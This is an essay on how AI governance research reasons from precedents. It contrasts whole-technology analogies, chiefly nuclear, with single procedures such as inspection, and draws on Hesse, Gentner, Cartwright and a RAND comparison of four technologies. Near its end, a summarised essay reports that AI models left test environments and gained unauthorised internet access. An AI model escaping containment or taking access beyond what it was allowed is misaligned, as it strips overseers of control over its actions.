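# Learning from specific institutions or from whole technologies in AI governance research

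## Two ways to learn from a precedent

AI governance research studies how governments, companies and international bodies could control the development and use of artificial intelligence. Few institutions made for AI have a long record, so researchers often turn to older technologies for guidance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear domain, and other researchers have looked to aviation, medicines, finance and the internet. Some researchers compare AI with an entire technology, while others take one procedure, such as inspection or licensing, and ask whether it would serve the same purpose for AI. These two kinds of comparison need different evidence.

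Suppose a government limits the computing power a company may use to train frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. Training is the computation by which a model acquires its abilities from data. How could the government know whether the company is complying?

One way to learn from a precedent starts with the claim that AI is like nuclear technology. Both have civilian and military uses, both grew out of scientific breakthroughs, both could do harm on a very large scale, and great powers compete over both. States responded to nuclear technology by creating the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. On this reasoning, AI also needs an agency with inspectors.

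Another answer starts from the inspectors' method, material accountancy, in which they compare a plant's records of its uranium and plutonium with what is physically there. This works when the material can be counted, nobody can build the weapon without it, and the inspectors may enter and measure. Anyone who reasons this way has to ask what would take the place of uranium in AI training. The usual candidate is the advanced computer chip, but the fit is imperfect. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, note that chips are harder to detect because they emit no radiation, and that the release of a finished model has no direct nuclear parallel.

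Comparing AI with whole technologies quickly leads to a proposal for an agency, but doesn't specify what the agency's inspectors would examine. The study of accountancy may not lead to a recommendation, but if it doesn't, the reader can see which condition was not met.

In an argument by analogy, philosophers call the past case the source and the case it is applied to the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes the simplest form of the argument, in which the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature or one like it. A whole-technology analogy is an argument of this kind that uses how an entire technology developed, or how states governed it, to infer how AI will develop or how states should govern it. A mechanism-level precedent is a single institutional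 procedure from another field that a researcher studies, apart from the technology it governs, as a possible model for AI.

### Two senses of "mechanism"

The word "mechanism" is confusing here because it can mean a procedure or the way the procedure works. An institutional mechanism is a designed procedure with actors, powers and steps. Examples include inspection, approval regulation and confidential reporting of near misses. Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a public body has judged the required tests and granted a licence. Near misses are events that could have caused harm but did not. A causal mechanism is the chain of steps by which such a procedure produces its effect.

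One procedure can work through more than one causal chain. *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012) gives the example of security cameras in car parks. The owner should make the cameras visible if they reduce theft by deterring thieves, but hide them if they reduce theft by letting the police catch thieves in the act, which also requires enough police nearby to make an arrest. *Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025) makes the same point about a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. The tax could cut sales by making the drinks cost more, provided shoppers notice the higher price and mind it more than they enjoy the drink. The higher price could also cut sales by reminding shoppers of a health warning, provided they remember the warning, connect it with the price and care about their health.

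An inspectorate for AI could likewise work by finding violations or by making developers expect that it would find them. Finding violations requires reliable measurement. Deterrence might work with cruder instruments, but it requires developers to believe that detection is likely and to fear the penalty. A government that copies the procedure without knowing which of these mechanisms produced the effect may leave out the part that was responsible for it.

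### Similarity between cases and causes within them

In a 1966 book on models and analogies in science, the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogical argument. Suppose the features of the source and the target are listed in two columns. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the columns, and vertical relations connect the items within one column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets may have inhabitants. Mars resembles the Earth in orbiting the sun, having moons and turning on its axis, and these similarities are horizontal relations. Whether having a moon helps a planet support life is a vertical relation, and Reid's argument depends on relations of this kind.

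Hesse required that the vertical relations be causal and that there be no compelling reason to deny that causal relations of the same kind could hold in the target. In the nuclear comparison, civilian and military uses, scientific origins and rivalry between great powers are all horizontal similarities, and none of them explains why nuclear inspection works, if it does. According to an excerpt from Rosenthal and Stern in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation of readings, the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is getting the highly enriched uranium or plutonium. That difficulty is why tracking the material is worthwhile. A researcher who wants to apply inspection to AI needs a counterpart to that fact, and the horizontal similarities do not supply one.

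Hesse's causal condition is probably too strict as a general rule. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, but he knew of no causal link from any of them to the attraction by points. However, Franklin also asked for an experiment to test his prediction. AI governance researchers can seldom run such a test before a government has to decide, so they have more reason than Franklin did to ask for the causal link in advance.

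Counting similarities doesn't show whether an inference from a precedent holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats a joke example from Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments, yet nobody would conclude that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do. Counting differences doesn't help either, because how much a difference matters depends on the inference. For example, Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across most of the economy and no single main application. An inspector enforcing a limit on computation need not know what the model is for, but AI's generality is a serious obstacle to a ban on military uses, since a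 hospital and an army can use the same model.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner has studied how people make and judge such comparisons. In her account, an analogy maps a system of relations from one case to another, whether or not the objects look alike. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) use the comparison of the atom with the solar system as an example. The sun attracts the planet and is more massive than it, and together these facts cause the planet to revolve around the sun. People carry this connected system over to the nucleus and the electron. They leave out the fact that the sun is hotter than the planet, because it isn't part of such a system.

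Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, tested which resemblances people recall and which they trust. Thirty students read 18 stories mixed with 14 others. In one, a hunter with featherless arrows shoots at a hawk and misses; she gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any earlier ones they were reminded of. Some of the new stories kept the causal plot but changed the characters. In one of these, a small country sells its computers to a neighbour whose missiles have missed. Others kept a bird and a hunter but changed the plot, so that an eagle gives away her feathers before the sportsman shoots her down with a bolt that carries them.

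The students recalled the original story 78 per cent of the time when the new story had similar characters, but only 44 per cent of the time when it had the same causal plot. They later rated how well one could draw conclusions from one story to the other, giving shared plots 4.40 on a five-point scale and shared characters 2.80. Shared surface features therefore did more to bring a case to mind, but the students judged shared relations to be a better basis for inference.

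These ratings are opinions about invented stories, so nobody could check whether the inferences were true. The instructions also warned the students against superficial resemblance, which could have biased their answers. Gentner and colleagues removed the warning for their second experiment and report the same general pattern across their studies. For evidence about accuracy rather than perceived soundness, they cite other experiments, in which people transferred a solution more accurately when the two problems matched in causal structure or underlying principle.

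Other researchers have objected that recalling stories in a laboratory is an artificial task. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes a later study that addressed this objection by using popular films that participants had already seen. Seventy per cent of participants drew on the matching film when it resembled the new situation on the surface, compared with 30 per cent when it did not. Experts in a field are better at recalling cases that share a structure with the new one. How well policy researchers do this is an open question, but if AI reminds someone of the atomic bomb, that is weak evidence that the bomb is the right precedent.

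Shared structure can also mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and Mars today, which is also frozen, is structurally more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But cold makes life less likely, and ancient Mars was probably the better place for it. Anyone reasoning by analogy therefore needs to know how each shared factor affects the outcome.

### Support factors

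In their book *Evidence-Based Policy*, the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie examine the step from "it worked there" to "it will work here". Weinberger (2014), in a review with the same title, lays out their argument as three premises: the policy had a positive effect in one population, it can play a similar causal role in the new one, and the support factors, the conditions that must hold for the cause to produce its effect, are present there too. Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the policy will help at least some people in the new place. It could still do more harm than good overall.

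A little algebra shows why a good result in one place is not enough. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, writes the outcome Y, in simplified form, as

Y = a + bX + W

where X is the policy, W stands for other causes that act independently of it, a is a baseline, and b stands for all the support factors together. An ideal randomised trial compares people who receive the policy with people who do not, and the difference in their average outcomes equals the average of b in that population times the difference in X. The trial therefore measures b where the trial took place. If b is zero somewhere else, the policy does nothing there, however careful the trial was.

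Small classes raised reading scores in Tennessee, but Hardie and Cartwright recount that the gain did not appear in California. The state introduced small classes quickly and on a large scale, so it had to hire less experienced teachers and take rooms away from other useful activities. California lacked the good teachers and spare classrooms that had been support factors in Tennessee.

A nutrition programme in Bangladesh failed in a less obvious way. It was modelled on a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave food to poor families and taught mothers how to feed their children. World Bank evaluators credited the Tamil Nadu programme, together with others in the same areas, with half to three quarters of the fall in malnutrition there. In Bangladesh, malnutrition after six years was as common inside the programme areas as outside, although the people caring for children had learned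 some of the lessons. Hardie and Cartwright attribute the failure to a difference in who controls the food, which is the mother in Tamil Nadu but the mother-in-law in Bangladesh. The lesson from Tamil Nadu might have carried over if it had been to educate whoever controls the food, rather than to educate the mother.

It is hard to know in advance which general description to choose. Weinberger points out that "educate whoever supervises the child" is just as general, fits Tamil Nadu if mothers do the supervising there, and could lead to different advice in Bangladesh. Generalising from nuclear inspection is hard for the same reason. The nuclear record fits both "count the scarce input", which points to chips, and "watch the few plants that can do the dangerous step", which points to data centres.

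Cartwright and colleagues add conditions that stop a cause from working, which they call derailers, and others that only weaken it. Some drinks manufacturers, for instance, found cheaper ways to make their product, so they did not need to raise prices as much after the tax. A limit on computing power would similarly be less effective if developers learned to get the same abilities from less computation.

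Weinberger also sees a limit to the whole method. While a missing support factor is a good reason to reject a policy, having every known factor in place is a weaker reason to adopt it, because perhaps nobody knows how much the effect shrinks when a factor is present but scarcer than before.

A historical precedent raises a further problem, because the institution's success may itself be in doubt. Cartwright and Hardie take the success as given and ask whether it can be repeated elsewhere. Hatz repeats two warnings from the nuclear literature, that we cannot directly observe what would have happened otherwise and that the sample is often a single case. John F. Kennedy feared in 1960 that 10, 15 or 20 countries would have a nuclear capacity by 1964, but as of 2023 only nine had nuclear weapons. Inspections may have helped keep the number low, but so may alliances, export controls and sanctions,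 which were in use over the same decades.

### Single episodes, and four questions

Some studies fit neither approach. They follow one historical episode, such as a single treaty or the failed negotiations over the atomic bomb in the 1940s. An episode is much narrower than a technology, but a government could not set it up again as it could a procedure. Studying one can help explain why people agreed or refused, but that explanation depends on conditions that may not hold for AI.

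Researchers don't always compare cases to transfer findings. Hatz finds that authors also use the nuclear analogy to borrow concepts, warn against what failed and make ambitious proposals thinkable, and argues that these uses don't require close similarity. That seems right, as long as readers don't treat a reason to investigate a proposal as evidence that it would work. A transferable finding has to meet a higher standard. It must still hold in the target case because the conditions it depends on are present there. Researchers can test for this by asking four questions about each case.

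1. What effect did people claim for the mechanism? "Inspection worked" could mean that inspectors found violations, that states refrained from them, or that rivals trusted one another more.
2. What evidence shows that the mechanism worked at home, in the field it came from? Long survival is not enough, and neither is a good outcome that several other measures could also explain.
3. Which support factors did it need? The answer depends on the causal chain, and may include a countable material, a legal right of entry or protection for people who report mistakes.
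4. Which of those support factors does AI have? Some may be absent now but within a legislature's power to create, as legal protection for people who report is. Others depend on the technology itself, and no statute will make a chip radioactive.

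## AI compared with nuclear technology as a whole

People have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and some fifty other things. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out over the rest. Some Americans use it to argue for speed. In 2024 the US-China commission that reports to Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Others cite the same history as a reason for restraint, often with a body like the IAEA in mind. Since the comparison can support either position, it doesn't settle much by itself, and a lot depends on which part of nuclear history a researcher picks.

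### How researchers use the nuclear precedent

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that mentioned artificial intelligence together with a nuclear term such as "nonproliferation" or "atoms for peace", then followed up references. She included works whose main subject was AI risk or governance and that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, works that make no recommendations, and calls to extend existing law to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons.

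The 43 remaining works show how researchers use the analogy, but not how often it leads to true conclusions, because the set would exclude researchers who studied nuclear history, found nothing useful for AI and recommended nothing.

She sorts the works by the problem they address. Some cover the years after the discovery of fission in 1938, when physicists could see that a bomb was possible and a few tried to control or prevent it. Others examine rivalry between states, or look for international agreements and institutions that could serve as models for AI. The newest deal with safety regulation within one country and often draw on the nuclear power industry. Trout (2024), for example, draws on nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator liable for accidents, caps that liability, and requires insurance or a government indemnity.

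Most works that discuss an IAEA for AI stress how poorly the model fits, whereas Hatz finds the work on domestic safety quite optimistic. This difference makes sense because a bomb and a power station pose different problems, and different institutions deal with them. "The nuclear analogy" is therefore really several analogies, and the ones researchers use have changed over time. Early studies often looked at the 1940s, while recent ones tend to look at later treaties and regulators. Hatz suggests that the most relevant comparison might shift faster than researchers can finish their studies.

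Hatz mainly argues that borrowed concepts, warnings and ambitious proposals can be useful even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), for instance, revive the idea of international control from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American proposal from 1946. Hatz adds that differences can also be instructive, because it is useful to know that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

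This defence is fair, but it means nothing could count against consulting the nuclear case, which offers a model if it resembles AI and a warning if it doesn't. Widening people's sense of what is possible can also lead them in different directions. The Manhattan Project does this as well as the plans for international control do, and the congressional commission drew on the Manhattan Project. A better test is whether the particular lessons drawn from the nuclear case are right.

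### Three lessons from the 1940s

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the new United Nations. Under the plan, countries would surrender nuclear technology to an international organisation, which would control the raw materials and monopolise every dangerous activity. The physicist Niels Bohr had already appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had set out a comprehensive scheme. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), whose study Hatz reviews, attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring.

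Zaidi and Dafoe also find it encouraging that great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and that influential people considered giving up a monopoly. Between 1944 and 1951, proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme got serious consideration. They attribute this to the bomb's spectacular impact and the sense of international crisis.

The episode can show at most that a shock gets radical controls a hearing, because nobody adopted the plan. There is little doubt that governments listened, but it is less certain why. The bomb arrived at the end of a world war, when states were building new international institutions anyway, and we can't observe how they would have responded in 1945 without Hiroshima.

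Two of the conditions look different for AI. AI has not caused a disaster like Hiroshima, and private companies build most advanced AI, whereas the American government owned what it was offering to give up. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports that participants at an expert workshop listed this second difference first when comparing the two technologies.

Even so, proposals for restraint are getting some attention without a catastrophe like Hiroshima. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* describes the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, urging his rivals to slow down together so that regulators can catch up. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed an order asking some AI companies to let the government review powerful new models 30 days before release. The order falls far short of an international monopoly, and a day later Ferguson's *AI Is the Most Dangerous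 Arms Race in History* (2026) described the AI races as "barely controlled". Nobody yet knows whether stronger measures would require a catastrophe.

Ord (2022) studied how well the Manhattan Project kept its secrets. In Hatz's summary, Ord documents how Soviet spying undermined the project's security. He argues that even if AI developers matched the security of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, key ideas would leak about as fast as they did from the American and British nuclear programmes, so rival teams would stay close behind. He therefore argues against putting off safety research until someone is about to build powerful AI, because the leader would then have hardly any time left to do it.

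The first half of this argument seems sound. Secrets leaked from a project that tried hard to keep them. The same can happen with AI only if a rival state badly wants the secrets and the project is large enough that many people know them. Both conditions probably hold.

It is less certain that leaked ideas lead to a close race. Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons spread quickly, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, yet few countries have built them. A country that had the design still had to make the plutonium or enriched uranium, and had to want the weapon enough to pay for it. Likewise, a rival that learns how to train a model but can't get the chips could fall far behind. But a rival that steals the finished model gets much more than any spy could have taken from Los Alamos. Ord's warning against counting on a secret lead therefore applies to AI too, but the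 nuclear record doesn't show how long that lead would last.

Other researchers have taken different lessons about secrecy from the same years. Grace (2015) studied the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to persuade his colleagues to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed. She judges his success limited or ambiguous at best, though his efforts probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy could do harm in AI policy by damaging deliberation inside an organisation and the trust that cooperation needs. None of this contradicts Ord, who asks whether anyone can keep the secret, because these researchers are concerned with the consequences of trying.

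According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation RAND, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because its leaders saw it as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. They infer that a rival will not find a plan fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. They contrast the Baruch Plan with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which in their view became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the bomb's further spread. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean.

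The lesson is too broad as stated, because the NPT also locks in an advantage. It recognises five nuclear powers and bars other members from acquiring nuclear weapons, yet nearly every state has joined. States will accept unequal terms if they can't catch up, don't want to, or get something in return. The Soviet case supports a narrower claim, that a rival that expects to catch up soon won't agree to give up the chance.

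The narrower claim probably applies to AI, because China is in a similar position. Kluth writes that as long as Beijing is slightly behind, it sees no way to ease off without losing. It is harder to say how much this motive mattered in 1946, because Zaidi and Dafoe list several other causes for the same failure.

All three lessons rest on a few decisions made over a few years, and depend very little on what nuclear technology is like as a whole. Whether reactors are safe has no bearing on why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. AI's generality, the most common objection to the analogy, is irrelevant to espionage. This protects the lessons from much criticism, but it also means that the general resemblance between AI and nuclear technology doesn't support them, so each relies on a single episode.

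### A concept from deterrence

Mutual assured destruction is the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapted it into Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), for a future in which states could build superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human intelligence. As Hatz explains it, rival states would be able to attack one another's critical AI infrastructure. A government would not try to dominate the others with superintelligence because it would expect them to disable its project first. MAIM is part of a larger strategy that also includes using AI to make the United States more competitive and keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

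Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) adapts mutual assured destruction to AI, but its logic differs a good deal. Mutual assured destruction threatens punishment after an attack, and a large nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. MAIM threatens sabotage before a rival finishes an AI project, so each government would have to notice the project, decide when it had gone too far and be able to stop it.

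Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. They allow that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, but they call it an ambiguous and unproven concept. If AI does improve gradually, a government that relied on MAIM would have no obvious threshold for striking a rival's project. It would have to choose one and convince the rival that it would strike at that point.

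The 2025 Israeli and US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow may be better evidence about MAIM than the Cold War is. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the strikes to long-standing fears about Iran's nuclear ambitions. MAIM relies on a similar threat to wreck a project before it is complete. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the strikes can't show what happens when both sides can wreck each other's projects.

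Deterrence theory also supports a proposal nearly opposite to MAIM. Baum and colleagues (2022) suggest that governments could threaten to retaliate against attacks on essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully. If the threat worked, governments would hesitate to carry out the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

Kluth's use of game theory has the same problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would do better by cooperating, but neither can trust the other to do so. Over many rounds they can reach stability, which is how he understands Cold War deterrence. He thinks AI is more like chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and crash unless one swerves. The strategist Thomas Schelling used this kind of situation to think about disasters that start by accident. Both games have a long history in nuclear strategy and they lead to different predictions,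 so choosing between them requires facts about AI.

Researchers can also combine a nuclear idea with ideas from other fields. Stafford and colleagues (2022), whose work Hatz also reviews, built a model of technology races from the nuclear security dilemma and the economics of patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This possibility is worth knowing about, but the evidence for it will have to come from how AI companies behave. Similarly, the concept that MAIM borrows helps researchers list what rivals would need to see and do, but it doesn't show that they could.

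### What the critics object to

Most critics of the analogy object to using nuclear governance as a template, while Hatz mostly defends the analogy's other uses. The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel. It supplies nuclear materials to some countries for energy and withholds them from countries that want weapons. This works only if the members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons, and their supply looks concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

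They don't expect this to be enough. Reports of large-scale smuggling to China suggest that chips already get past tight controls, and Chinese companies could eventually learn to make the chips themselves. Better algorithms also get more out of the same hardware. If freely available models just behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have less reason to stockpile restricted chips.

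This is the best argument in their article, because they identify the condition the nuclear procedure depends on and explain why AI may not meet it. Hatz can accept all of it and call it a cautionary lesson. The argument is strong against a plan to stop the spread of advanced AI but much weaker against a plan to delay it, since Horowitz and Kahn themselves say that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up.

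They would rather use models such as the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. They argue that these all manage capabilities that many states and people already have, and AI is similar in this respect. But they don't show that any of these institutions achieved its purpose, or what it needed to succeed. This is therefore another analogy, and it needs the same checks as the nuclear one.

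Horowitz and Kahn also object that working on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from something more practical. Hatz would answer that policymakers already use the analogy, so somebody should examine it. That justifies reviews like hers, but not many more proposals for an agency.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) includes a table of ten features that nuclear weapons and AI share and ten that only AI has. Klyman and Piliero conclude that the differences matter more, a conclusion that can't come from counting because the two lists are the same length. The left-hand column below restates some of these differences, and the other columns give a lesson that each difference weakens and a lesson it barely affects.

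| Only AI … | Nuclear lesson this weakens | Nuclear lesson this barely affects |
|---|---|---|
| is general-purpose | Allow peaceful uses and restrict military ones | Key ideas leak to determined rivals |
| is decentralised and often openly available | Stop the spread by watching a few suppliers | A rival that expects to catch up rejects a plan that freezes its position |
| has private companies in the lead | Governments can hand the technology to an international body | Make operators liable for accidents |
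| has not yet caused mass deaths | A shock gets radical proposals a hearing | Secrecy can damage trust |
| is becoming much cheaper | Control a scarce input | Regulators need technical expertise of their own |

Klyman and Piliero's main argument is that civilian use can be separated from military use in nuclear technology but not in AI. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States therefore has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. Klyman and Piliero argue that an AI system that helps chemists design drugs, by contrast, could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They slightly overstate the separation in nuclear technology, since some countries extract plutonium to make new reactor fuel, but the contrast with AI holds.

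The other worry is that finished models will spread. Companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, and governments built two. Once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop people from copying it, and they can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further on dangerous data. An agreement about who may build advanced models would not apply to the copies.

Klyman and Piliero still draw some lessons from nuclear technology. They want the United States and China to talk, and to share safety technology as the United States did with permissive action links, coded locks that restrict access to nuclear weapons. Ding (2024), whose study Hatz reviews, examined cases in which the United States cooperated or failed to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union or Russia and with China. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical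 cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A lock for AI would therefore be easiest to share if it were simple, but nobody has yet shown that a simple one exists.

For most other purposes, Klyman and Piliero prefer precedents in which states limited their behaviour rather than the technology. Their examples include the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, and the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restrains dangerous manoeuvres and requires advance notice of them. They suggest that states could similarly notify each other of large training runs. These precedents are narrower and more usable than a comparison with nuclear technology as a whole, but Klyman and Piliero describe what the states promised and say almost nothing about whether they complied.

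An essay in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026 repeats several of these differences. Minval carried it in Russian, and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarised it in Romanian. The essay also makes a less familiar objection, that the analogy overstates how well nuclear non-proliferation worked. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, which came with security guarantees, access to markets and a threat to withdraw military support. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies. The non-proliferation regime did little to stop states that were determined to have the bomb and could withstand outside pressure, such as India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

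They think luck also played a large part in avoiding nuclear war. According to the Minval text, a Soviet submarine nearly used a nuclear torpedo against American naval forces during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the Americans planned to invade Cuba without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear presence there. Ferguson instead credits strategic doctrine and arms control with stabilising the Cold War, and thinks AI needs the same.

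The argument that luck kept the peace during the Cold War is a stronger objection to the comparison than any list of differences between AI and nuclear technology. Hatz has an answer for people who say the two are too different, but this objection concerns the nuclear record itself. If luck kept the peace, the Cold War is weak evidence that deterrence works, and weak support for proposals based on deterrence, including MAIM. Hatz could reply that near misses make good warnings and that she already reports the lack of counterfactuals as a limit. That is true, but it only justifies drawing warnings from the Cold War.

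Researchers can also use the same list of countries to compare more than a dozen national decisions, rather than relying on a single story about the atomic age. The list includes examples of particular policy tools, such as security guarantees and access to markets, that they could study separately from nuclear weapons.

The essay itself relies on the analogy when it turns to public opinion. Recent reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their models had left test environments and gained unauthorised internet access caused alarm in Washington. In the essay's view, however, these incidents are unlikely to produce lasting political pressure, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not done large-scale damage. It argues that AI has not had its Hiroshima and that the world can't wait for one before acting. The idea that a catastrophe turns fear into political action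 comes from the 1940s, and it is close to what Zaidi and Dafoe found.

Some critics keep a nuclear comparison but make it narrower. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security studies centre at Stanford, compares AI with nuclear winter rather than with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that domestic governance of AI is more urgent than international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

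Gibbons focuses on the rule that the US president alone can order a nuclear launch. She sees a similar concentration of power in the heads of AI companies who decide when to release a model. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first. A company could adopt a similar rule for releases, but it would have to cover a different sort of decision, because a missile can kill within half an hour, while a released model does its harm later, through the people who misuse it.

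## AI compared with several technologies at once

If AI resembles nuclear technology in some ways and the internet in others, studying both should make a researcher less likely to copy a policy that fits only one of them. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report, Vermeer (2024) compared generative AI, which produces text and images, with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering.

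Vermeer chose these four technologies mainly because influential people already wanted to govern AI in ways that resembled how they had been governed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested an international body like the IAEA. Others had called for openness, which was the norm among the internet's designers, or for a pause in research, as geneticists had done. Vermeer also wanted the technologies to differ from one another so that he could draw a wider variety of lessons. These reasons are sensible, but they made him unlikely to choose a technology that nobody had yet mentioned in the AI debate.

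### Three themes from four histories

Vermeer draws three themes from these histories: governance depends on lasting agreement about norms, physical things are easier to control than knowledge or software, and governments and private organizations have to work together.

The internet is Vermeer's best case for private-sector leadership. The US government paid for the early research and left the engineers free to decide how the network should work. They developed its standards through open documents called Requests for Comments, and in 1995 the National Science Foundation gave up its backbone network to private operators. A drawback of this approach for the government was that the engineers' standards body once refused its request to change the protocols to allow lawful access to communications. Vermeer also points out that the early internet posed no obvious risk to human safety or national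 security, whereas people have worried about such risks from AI since it began.

Encryption is his cautionary example. In the 1970s academics invented public key cryptography, which opened strong encryption to many new uses. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop the funding of this research and then used arms-export rules to limit its spread. After bad press and hearings in Congress, the agency began talking to academics in 1979, and they agreed on a limited security review. Over the next two decades banks, shops and hospitals came to need encryption, companies felt shut out of the decisions, and the agreement collapsed. A National Academies report criticized the export controls in 1996, and the government dropped most of them within a few years. By then the controls had put weak "export-grade" encryption into technical standards, and researchers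 were still finding security holes linked to it in 2023.

Genetic engineering provides both a success and a failure. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and many of them voluntarily halted experiments until they understood the risks. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed to resume the research under restrictions. Calls for similar restraint in editing human embryos failed. In 2018 a Chinese scientist claimed to have created the first babies from edited embryos, in breach of Chinese regulations, and he later received a three-year prison sentence. Vermeer explains that the earlier debate was narrow and technical and involved a fairly small community, while the later one involved more people, more money and ethical questions that were harder to settle.

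The changes within encryption and genetics are more informative than the differences between the four technologies. Encryption software was never a physical thing that inspectors could count, so its lack of physical form can't by itself explain why controls had some success at first and failed later. Vermeer's explanation is the agreement on norms, but commercial demand also grew enormously over the same years and may have undermined both the agreement and the controls. The explanation is also somewhat circular, because people who agree with a rule are likely to follow it. A government would need to know how to get competing AI companies to agree, and Asilomar is weak evidence about that.

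### Scoring AI on four attributes

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, genetic engineering and encryption, and concludes that it is "like all these examples, and none of them". He thinks the right model depends on the kind of AI being governed. If AI poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and involves physical assets that governments can monitor, an international structure like the nuclear one may suit it. If the risks are minimal, the internet may be the better model. If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, he suggests looking to genetic engineering and being wary of repeating what governments did with encryption.

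This improves on a single analogy because it identifies facts about AI that would change the advice, but somebody still has to decide what those facts are. Vermeer compares the four technologies on the attributes below. The last two columns are a worked example added here, applying his attributes to a frontier model running in a guarded data centre and to a model that anyone can download. "Dual use" means having both civilian and military uses.

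| Attribute | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering | Example: guarded frontier model | Example: downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No | Yes | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

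The guarded model matches nuclear technology on all four attributes and each of the other technologies on two. The downloadable model matches encryption on all four, nuclear technology and genetic engineering on two each, and the internet on one.

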